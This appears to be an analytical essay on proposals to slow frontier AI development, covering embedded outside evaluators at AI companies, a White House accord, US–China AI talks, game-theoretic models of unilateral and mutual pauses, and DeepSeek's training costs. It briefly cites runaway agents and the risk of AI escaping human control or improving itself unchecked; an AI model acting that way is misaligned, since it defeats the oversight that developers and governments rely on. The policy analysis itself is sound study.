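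The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI endorsed the idea within twenty-four hours, according to Martin in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Officials in Washington were less enthusiastic, and Qi (2026) describes the two main replies in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium on 15 September and said that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the companies should answer for what they create, but that the country had to stay ahead.

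Johnson rejected something Amodei had not proposed. In the essay, pacing means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it. It "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Bessent's reply is harder to dismiss, because even a mild slowdown shrinks a lead.

### What each step depends on

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. In the first, the only unilateral one, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic immediately committed to this and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. A company can admit evaluators and still train at full speed, so this step does not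 slow development and the disarmament argument hardly applies to it.

The slowdown begins with the second step, which requires other companies to cooperate. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law can treat an agreement among rivals to produce less as a cartel.

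The plan would be conditional restraint for each company, but unilateral restraint for the United States if it began before China had agreed to anything. Johnson and Bessent have reason to worry about that. Amodei maintains that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. That can be true only if the slowdown is short compared with the lead, or if something slows China as well. He intends export controls to slow China. When he restated the plan in November, he paired talks with Beijing with "holding the line on export controls", which means continuing to deny China the best chips.

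The third step depends on China and commits democratic governments to very little. They would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

In his second essay, Amodei outlined a law that would make the first two steps compulsory. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors without human direction), and pacing of frontier development generally. The law would bind every company at once, so none would need to join a cartel, but it would do nothing about China.

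The same essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", then adds in a parenthesis that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise is odd because in February Anthropic had given up its commitment to pause alone. The promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, but Anthropic alone would judge whether its condition had been met.

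### How an evaluator could reassure a rival

Martin thinks Anthropic and OpenAI see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other will not take advantage. The situation Martin describes is closer to a trust dilemma, where an inspector can change the outcome. In a true prisoner's dilemma, assurance makes no difference.

Suppose two companies each promise to spend three months testing every new model before using it to build the next. Neither can see how the other uses its models internally, and product launches reveal little about this. An evaluator working inside both companies could look at training runs, talk to staff, and publish a verdict on whether each had kept its promise, without revealing how either company trains its models.

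Even an evaluator who misses many cheats can make holding back the better choice. In the trust dilemma of the first section, a company raced because it put the chance of its rival's restraint at 60 per cent and needed at least two thirds to hold back. Of 100 such rivals, 60 would keep their promise and 40 would secretly break it. An evaluator who correctly clears 95 per cent of the honest companies but is fooled by 30 per cent of the cheats would clear 57 honest companies and 12 dishonest ones. A cleared rival would therefore be honest in 57 cases out of 69, or 83 per cent, which is enough for the company to hold back. Holding back remains the better choice as long as fewer than about 71 per cent of the cheats fool the evaluator.

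If being left behind is a disaster, so that restraining alone scores −4, the threshold rises to six sevenths, or about 86 per cent. A verdict that is right 83 per cent of the time is then no longer enough, and the inspector must miss fewer than 24 per cent of cheats. An inspector good enough for two companies worried about market share might be useless to two governments that each expect second place to be ruinous.

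The first evaluators come from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) compares them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Six METR employees have equipment and workspace at Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

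OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. METR now works inside both companies, which makes it the closest thing the industry has to a common inspector.

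METR published two reports about Anthropic on 5 November. In one of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic let METR publish this disagreement.

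The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is less encouraging. It examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, which is close to what a pacing agreement would have to monitor. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason is fair, but it creates a problem for the whole scheme, because a rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic would need to see that same evidence and instead has to take METR's word. METR itself was unsure, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

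In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that rivals cannot take METR's word because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke, and is too close to the people it inspects. An accountant would have to withdraw from an audit over ties like those METR has acknowledged: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

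Gyges wrote a month before the access began, and the November review is some evidence against the charge of dependence. METR's lack of authority also matters less for reassuring a rival than for protecting the public. OpenAI needs METR to report truthfully whether Anthropic has kept its word, not to be able to stop Anthropic. If Anthropic threw the evaluators out, OpenAI would suspect it had broken its word. The social ties are a bigger problem abroad, because officials in Beijing have little reason to believe an American nonprofit that shares a building with staff of the companies it inspects.

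### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI of any kind. Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term the same day.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control that companies building frontier models should have. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and how they behave, a separate internal team checks those controls, an independent auditor or evaluator checks them again, and a board committee oversees all of it. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

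None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. The accord supports a weaker version of Amodei's first step, since it does not require outside auditors to have employee-like access. It provides only a forum for his second step. It also has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

Its signatories and sponsors already disagree about whether it is finished. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. A promise without penalties can work among companies that want to keep it, if each can see what the others are doing. But it doesn't restrain a company that would rather race. To restrain such a company, Amodei needs the law that Trump has so far resisted.

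### The channel to Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the talks as candid and constructive. On 25 September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. The two governments also agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's foreign ministry published its own list of results on 26 September.

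*中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?", 2026), a commentary by Wang Zhiyuan on the Chinese business site Huxiu, connects the channel with a near miss that CNN reported on 18 September. In the spring, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the resulting report wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and rejected it. Neither government has linked this episode to the channel. Wang infers the connection from the dates, which suggest it but don't prove it.

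Wang says the hotline deals with accidents but not the race itself, which seems right. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had kept chip controls off the agenda, and the two sides had not agreed who would decide whether an incident was serious enough to report. Still, the hotline could help with pacing later by giving officials some practice in telling each other the truth about their models. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) describe a similar need for a "habit of talking" in *Before the first AI crisis*.

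Speaking in New York on 10 November, Bessent described larger hopes for the dialogue. He said it would advance at the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, no public statement had specified who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

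The main result Bessent announced after the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November was that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that no major operation should begin without a human. He described the agreement in a CNBC interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained by the end of the month how this would work. The agreement may be valuable, given the story of the cargo ship, but it covers only how armies use AI and doesn't limit how fast companies improve it.

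Bessent added that competition would continue and that American companies needed to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres.

EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. These public positions are nearly the reverse of what the disarmament argument assumes, which is that China is the side that will not cooperate. Xi's statement is weak evidence of China's willingness, because he did not offer to slow any Chinese company, and the country that is behind has an obvious interest in rules that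 bind the country that is ahead. But it is at least as good as the evidence from American assertions that Beijing would never agree.

### Whether anything has slowed

The companies that endorsed pacing have continued to release models. On the day of the accord, OpenAI announced products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were both on sale by mid-November, and Google described its safety tests of another new model, Gemini 4 Argon, in October. However, OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra left its customers waiting 75 days for a new flagship. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

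A delay in one company's products doesn't show that capabilities are improving more slowly, least of all inside the companies.

A fast run of releases would not prove that pacing had failed. Amodei warned in September that progress "will still seem fast". Suppose a company's models used to improve by one unit a month and, with AI doing more of the research, could now improve by two. If the company holds itself to one and a half, it gives up a quarter of its possible speed but still moves 50 per cent faster than before, so to an outsider it looks as if it has broken its promise.

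To tell the difference, someone would have to know how fast the company could have gone. METR tried to estimate something close to this at Anthropic, but most of the best evidence is not public. The companies have not said what rate of progress they would consider slow enough. Without a specific rate, an evaluator can check that a company tested its models carefully but not that it slowed down. Legislation that set speed limits would have to specify one.

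### Whose interests a slowdown would serve

The call came from leading AI companies, and critics suspect them of wanting to keep their lead. Amodei acknowledges that people have long accused Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture (shaping the rules to suit itself). He weakens his case by promising that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A rule that slowed every company equally would keep the leaders ahead, and smaller firms might struggle more to afford audits and evaluators.

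The financial evidence about the leaders' motives is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week after the essay, so the call to slow down was expensive if it was meant as marketing. Altman said that OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", although Basu notes that it was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Martin argues that even executives who sincerely want to slow down face market pressure not to. That pressure is a good reason to doubt that they will slow down voluntarily, but it also weakens the claim that they called for a slowdown to please investors.

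Chinese commentators suspect a national motive. The experts cited in Qi's article in the *Global Times*, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, see no real conflict between the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse a moratorium. They argue that both groups want to contain China and preserve American dominance because China is catching up. They warn that this zero-sum thinking could split the global supply chain for AI.

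They are right that Amodei wants to keep the lead. He writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants to keep the chip controls. But he called for pacing because of an American company's runaway agents and the speed of research at American companies. Those dangers would exist even if China had no AI industry, so it is hard to see safety as a mere pretext.

The more serious difficulty is that if both countries froze development today, the United States would stay ahead, so China might gain less from the freeze. In the trust dilemma table, mutual restraint is worth 4 to each side and racing alone is worth 3. Suppose that being frozen in second place reduces the value of mutual restraint to 3.2 for China. China would then hold back only if it thought the chance of American restraint was above 10/11, rather than 2/3. If the value fell below 3, China would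 race whatever it expected the United States to do. Dodge and Hochberg object that Beijing gains whenever everyone slows, but this is true only if China slows less than the others, which a verified freeze would prevent. Washington could make restraint more attractive to China by relaxing its chip controls, but Amodei's third step rules that out.

In his most recent statement, posted on X late on 6 December, Amodei wrote that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He put the chances of China joining at "very low", but added, "but we should try". The freeze would also have to be verifiable, according to Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026). This was softer than his position in November, when he called a pause infeasible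 and undesirable, but it still depended on China. Lifland would have the United States pause first and negotiate during the pause, whereas Amodei would negotiate first. The president who would have to make the offer had told the Shenzhen meeting, two and a half weeks before Amodei's post, that he opposed global rules.

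## What models predict when the leader slows alone

Amodei's condition, that America should pause only if China does, assumes that America would lose its lead if it paused alone. Whether it would, and how soon, depends on how fast the follower moves once the leader has stopped. Economists and philosophers have modeled this formally. Their models don't measure how far behind China is, but they show the conditions under which a lone pause would amount to disarming. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents the most detailed of these models.

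### How long a halted leader stays ahead

A leader six months ahead might seem to have six months to spare. But part of the follower's speed comes from the leader. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, splits the follower's progress into its own research and diffusion, which is the progress it gets from the leader's ideas, publications, products or staff. In its simplest form, the equation is:

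*follower's progress per month = a + δG*

Here *a* is the follower's own research, *G* is the gap in capability, and *δ* is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. In the full model, *a* grows as the follower gets more compute (chips, data centres and electricity) and better AI systems to help with its research.

Suppose the leader and the follower each improve by one unit a month, with the follower six units behind. The follower gains 0.2 units a month from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, which is proportional to the gap, at 13.3 per cent of it per month. If the leader halts, the follower slows as the gap shrinks, because there is less left to copy. After six months, when it would have caught up at its old speed, it is still 1.9 units behind and moving at less than half that speed. It catches up after about 12 months, by which time it is advancing by only 0.2 units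 a month. In general, the catch-up time is ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ*, where *G* is the gap when the leader halts, *a* is the follower's monthly progress from its own research, and *δ* is the monthly diffusion rate as a fraction of the gap.

Gan's own figures are close to these. The calendar lag is six months, the catch-up time is 12 months, and 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. The first two numbers are assumptions, not findings. Gan took them from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had offered them as judgements, and then calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. Nobody has measured the resulting 81 per cent.

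If diffusion matters less than that, the leader has less time. Gan keeps the six-month lag and varies the rest:

| Share of the follower's initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 7.6 months |
| None | 6.0 months |
| None, with as much compute as the leader | 4.4 months |

The last figure is below six because the leader covered the same ground earlier, with fewer chips than either side has now.

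The 12-month case depends on a follower whose own research is only as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. China has several large AI companies and is probably faster than that, so I would not rely on the full 12 months in its case.

A leader that slows down without halting does better here than in the first section's arithmetic, where a leader at half speed eventually lost its lead. In the example above, the gap shrinks from six units to 2.25 and stays there, because at that distance the follower's research and copying together only match the leader's slower pace. The follower never overtakes as long as the leader moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. But if the leader later had to halt completely, the smaller gap would let the follower catch up in just under seven months instead of 12.

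Gan also compares ways of lengthening the catch-up time. Halving the rate of diffusion, which represents better security around algorithms, adds 2.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which represents limits on chips, adds 1.3 months. The model leaves out the cost and feasibility of both measures, so this doesn't prove that security is better than chip controls. Still, a leader that plans to pause has good reason to secure its algorithms first.

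### When slowing alone raises the danger

The purpose of slowing down is to avoid a catastrophe, so the risk of one matters as well as whether the leader keeps its lead. Gan's model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. Each month carries some risk of catastrophe, both from using powerful models and from training stronger ones whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research lowers both risks. With no rival, a leader at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. This figure is another judgement from the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. If a follower is racing too, the global chance is 80 per cent.

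The table gives the global chance of catastrophe for five policies the leader could choose while the follower races. The first column of results assumes that the danger ends everywhere once either country finishes, and the second assumes that both countries continue until they finish.

| Leader's policy | Danger ends with the first finisher | Both carry on to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
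| 12-month pause at the start, with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute to capability research and 25% to safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Researchers restricted to older models | 87% | 97% |
| A ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

When the leader has no rival, the ceiling lowers the danger from 75 to 65 per cent and the restriction to older models lowers it to 68. With a rival, both policies do harm because they slow the leader late, when its models are already very capable. Three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the capability range, which a leader at full speed crosses in about three months. A leader that slows down there gives the follower time to catch up, and the follower learns about safety only half as fast. Under the ceiling, the follower's share of the global risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47. In this model, a government that waits until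 models are visibly dangerous before slowing them down, as would be natural, starts at close to the worst time.

An early pause works better because safety knowledge reduces the danger at every later stage. A year of safety research at the ordinary rate cuts that danger to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. During the pause the leader also moves its research compute into safety, so it learns about safety a little over twice as fast. It restarts just before the follower catches up. If the leader instead pauses for a year and gives all its compute to customers, it learns about safety at only half the ordinary rate and loses the lead, and the chance of catastrophe is 71 per cent.

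The fall from 80 to 29 per cent depends heavily on what happens after the first country finishes. Gan's main case assumes that this country also ends the danger from the other country's programme, for example through a defensive intervention. That is a strong assumption when the rival has nuclear weapons. If the other country continues its programme, the pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent.

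Sharing what the leader learns during the pause recovers much of the loss. If the follower adopts half of the leader's progress in safety, the 94 per cent falls to 47. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that rivals would accept such help because no country wants another to lose control of its AI. They point out that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A leader could share AI safety methods without any agreement, but it would have to separate them from the methods that make models more capable, which is not always easy.

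### Why a mutual pause runs out of time

In Gan's main case, a rival's cooperation adds little during the first year of a pause. A 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 29 per cent when the leader pauses alone. But a mutual pause can last longer, which lowers the risk to 7 per cent after 24 months and 2.3 per cent after 36.

But a mutual pause becomes harder to police as it goes on. Both countries stop improving their models, so the gap between them stays the same, but their stock of chips keeps growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that secretly resumes research on the first day therefore needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. It needs 8.6 months if it waits a year, and 5.7 months if it waits two.

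Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on the chance of being caught before the follower could catch up. In Gan's example, complying is worth 2.5 to each country and cheating successfully is worth 3.2. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country resumes and both race, which is worth 1.0. Cheating and complying are therefore worth the same when the chance of being caught is 32 per cent. The less time inspectors have, the more it costs to reach that chance, because they must search harder. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it will spend no more than 1.5 on inspections. Under Gan's cost assumptions, that is enough for a 32 per cent chance of detection only if inspectors have at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather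 race than pay for them.

The date is much less certain than its decimal point suggests. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the price of monitoring is also illustrative. Halving that price extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If the leader needs two months to resume research after an alarm, the limit falls to month 10.9. If both countries verifiably do the same safety research, it rises to month 25.5. All of these limits are shorter than the five-year pause the AI Futures Project has proposed, which is more than three times as long as Gan's baseline allows.

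Deterrence here also means only that cheating is not worth the risk. At the 32 per cent threshold, a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68 per cent of the time.

Both high and low danger can undermine the agreement. If a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, a leader that catches the follower cheating would rather stay paused than join the race. The follower knows this, so no amount of inspection deters it. The leader's threat to race becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and the agreement then lasts until month 10.4. If Gan starts from a danger of 25 per cent instead of 75, the threat is believable from the beginning, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement fails almost at once.

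One of Gan's side results suggests that a leader can regain a lost lead if the follower depends heavily enough on copying. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader does nothing until the pause ends. The follower overtakes, but the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6, because once the follower is ahead it has nobody to copy, and its own research is only 13 per cent as fast as the leader's at the same level of capability. In that case, Gan's time limit matters only if even a temporary lead is valuable, for instance because a country could use it to attack.

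### Four worlds, and one in which the leader should pause anyway

Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma, but Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the type of game depend on the circumstances. (Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.) In their model, a country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, where *W*, the winner's advantage, is how much better it is to come first than second. If either country loses control of the technology, both get −*C*. The winner has a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it raced and none if it paused, but pausing makes a country less likely to win.

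The model produces four "strategic worlds". The figures below come from applying its formulas to a winner-takes-all race with a moderately uncertain outcome. A "clear leader" means a side with a 90 per cent chance of winning if both sides race.

| World | What happens | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Even match, *C* below 0.8 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | Even match, *C* between 0.8 and 2.2 |
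| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | Clear leader, *C* below 2.2 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Even match or clear leader, *C* above 2.2 |

In Subversion, the leader is right to pause even though the follower exploits it, which is the outcome the disarmament argument warns about. If the leader races, it has a 90 per cent chance of winning, but a 15 per cent chance of disaster if it wins. If it pauses while the follower races, its chance of winning falls only to 81 per cent and its own risk of disaster disappears. When losing control is as bad as winning is good (*C* = 1), pausing is worth 0.78 to the leader and racing 0.62. In an even match, pausing lowers the chance of winning by more, from 50 to 32 per cent, so it is worth 0.22 and racing 0.28.

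With the same moderate uncertainty, the leader should pause even against a racing rival if *C* is greater than 6.3*Wq* − 1, where *q* is the leader's chance of losing if both race. If *C* = 1 and the winner takes everything, the leader should pause alone if its chance of winning is above about 68 per cent. The disarmament argument against pausing alone is therefore strongest when the two sides are nearly level.

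A country that "pauses" in this model can still win the race, so pausing is closer to slow, careful development than to a halt. The model also treats the choice as a single decision, whereas a real leader could pause, watch its rival and change its mind. And it ends when one country succeeds, so it leaves out the danger from a loser that keeps developing AI, a danger that was large in Gan's results.

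A government's choice depends on how much harm it believes losing control would do. Roussel and colleagues argue that the belief that it would do serious harm is becoming more common, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. Polls of Americans are weak evidence of what officials in Washington believe and even weaker evidence of what officials in Beijing believe, and Trump's refusal to slow down in September 2026 is evidence against the claim.

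### When knowing more makes a race worse

A country needs to know how far its rival has got to tell whether it is a clear leader, but this knowledge can be dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that each choose how careful to be, where more care means slower progress. They found that the risk of disaster can rise as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities, which Roussel and colleagues call an information hazard. A team that learns it is level with a rival has much more reason to think that skipping a precaution will decide the race than a team that does not know where it stands.

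Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024) qualify this result by studying both what countries know and how decisive the race is. In contest theory, a race is decisive if a small edge in capability makes victory nearly certain. They work out how careful countries would be under different assumptions about what each knows.

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the case for pausing depends on how decisive the race is. In an even match with moderate uncertainty, a country should pause against a racing rival if losing control is at least 2.2 times as bad as winning is good. If the race is twice as decisive, that threshold rises to 8.9, because a little corner-cutting is much more likely to bring victory. Greater decisiveness has the opposite effect on a leader with a comfortable advantage. An advantage that gave it an 82 per cent chance of winning now gives it 95 per cent, which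 is high enough for it to pause. News that two countries are level is therefore most dangerous in a decisive race, while news of a large lead can make the leader more willing to pause. The model can only illustrate the effect of such news, because its uncertainty concerns the technology and not the rival's position.

The embedded evaluators described in the previous section face this problem. A report that a company has kept its promise to wait reassures its rivals, but a report on how close the company is to automating its research might make them speed up. That is an argument for publishing verdicts on compliance while keeping details of progress confidential, and a partial defence of Anthropic's redactions in METR's October assessment.

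### Is second place worse than the race?

All of these results depend on the winner's advantage. In an even match, halving it lowers the cost at which a country should pause alone from 2.2 to 0.6. Gan's time limit is just as sensitive to this advantage. Gan sets the value of strategic control at four times the value of surviving without it. With the other numbers unchanged, a country has reason to cheat secretly only if control is worth more than twice as much as survival. Below that, the time limit disappears.

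In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give its owners complete dominance over everyone else. He also thought a healthy lead would let America "cash in" some of its time for safety research, and then negotiate from strength. This is the same idea as Carlsmith's burning a lead, but America would need to get the lead first.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, James Fearon doubts that the prize is so large. To dominate a nuclear power, a country would have to destroy all its weapons in a first strike or build a perfect defence against them. It could not test either plan realistically, and the defender could respond with decoys, random movements, computers kept off networks and other ways of delivering its bombs. If Fearon is right, coming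 second would be uncomfortable but survivable. Rendall and colleagues reply that nobody can predict what a superintelligence could do, and compare the attempt to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. The comparison is fair, but it also undermines any confidence that the winner would control what it had built.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of Rendall's co-authors, had already argued in 2025 that espionage could make a technical advantage short-lived. Building on this point, Katzke and Futerman argue that the leader gains little from racing if spies can steal its work, and that a frightened rival has more reason to attack if they can't. They see three ways the leader could race without a serious risk of war, but none helps it much. The rival might not have noticed that superintelligence matters, in which case there is no race to win. The leader might hide its project,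 which is unlikely given the buildings, energy and staff it needs. Or the rival might expect to win, in which case the race is so close that nobody has time for safety.

The danger of attack is also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues take it seriously but admit that it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. Many officials still consider superintelligence science fiction. That might change quickly if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, or if there were already a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

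In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that a rival's fear of a decisive AI advantage could lead to a preventive attack, even though they think such an advantage may well be impossible. They propose that the United States show it would not use AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could. Such a promise is hard to believe, because overwhelming power might change both what American leaders stand to gain and what they want. But a rival that already doubts a decisive advantage is possible might need only a little reassurance to hold back. This sort of restraint could reduce the fear of coming second even if the leader keeps developing AI at full speed.

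Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues instead for acceleration. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defines as a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields. In that period, countries know that something important is coming but cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty contributed to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union. The longer the period before AGI lasts, the more chances countries have to misjudge each other. Once AGI arrives, it might help by letting governments simulate how a blockade or sanctions would look to the other side.

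Kreps's argument does not show that second place is worse than the race. America and China reaching AGI together would satisfy it, and she wants them to treat AGI as shared infrastructure rather than a secret weapon. Her argument also depends on rivals seeing each other's progress through published tests and the scale of training. Kreps admits that a country that opens up while its rival stays secretive could lose out. Racing makes that worse, since companies afraid of helping their competitors publish less. And if Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman are right, more visibility could tempt closely matched rivals to cut corners.

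Miles Brundage, whose essay follows Kreps's, thinks speed is the danger. He argues that competition already leads companies to skimp on safety, and notes that outside testers now often get days or weeks with a new model, where companies once held some models back for many months. He and Kreps also disagree about timing. Kreps, writing in 2025, expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Acceleration might spare the world a decade of dangerous uncertainty on her timetable, but it would save a few months at most on his, and a leader in Gan's model would use those months for safety research.

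## DeepSeek and the problem of measuring a rival's progress

Every model in the previous section takes the follower's lag as an input, so someone has to measure it first. The most famous recent claim about that lag used an accurate number that most people misread. In January 2025, news spread that DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, had matched the best American AI models for less than $6 million. Investors wondered why American companies needed to spend billions on chips, and Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, writes that US technology stocks lost $1 trillion in value. Politicians in Washington were also alarmed.

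### What the $6 million paid for

The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which the company published with its V3 model that December. DeepSeek counted the hours its chips spent training V3 and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls.

| Stage of training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
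|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the whole run took about 57 days.

DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million for V3 covers one successful training run. DeepSeek said it excludes earlier research and the experiments used to choose V3's design and data. The figure also omits salaries and prices the chips as if the company had rented them by the hour. V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, and the cost of building that model is left out too. A company that already had the recipe, the data and the R1-series model could repeat the run for about $5.6 million. DeepSeek spent more than that to develop V3, but outsiders don't know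 how much more.

People also applied V3's $5.576 million figure to R1, the model that caused the alarm. R1 is a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers), which DeepSeek built from V3 and released on 20 January 2025. The figure did not include R1's extra training, but this mistake mattered less, because Epoch AI estimates that R1 took only about 18 per cent more computation in total than V3.

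Later checks support the number itself. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each parameter (adjustable number) the model uses. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over the reported hours, each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. That is roughly a third of the H800's rated speed at 16-bit precision, which is ordinary for a well-run job. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a slightly different formula and gets 2.5 million hours, a tenth below DeepSeek's figure.

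V3 was still cheap to train for its time. Llama 3.1 405B, from the American company Meta, needed 30.84 million GPU hours on better chips for comparable or worse performance, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). But American companies could train models cheaply too. OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, took 2.1 million GPU hours, according to the table of disclosed training runs in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). It scores about the same as R1 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

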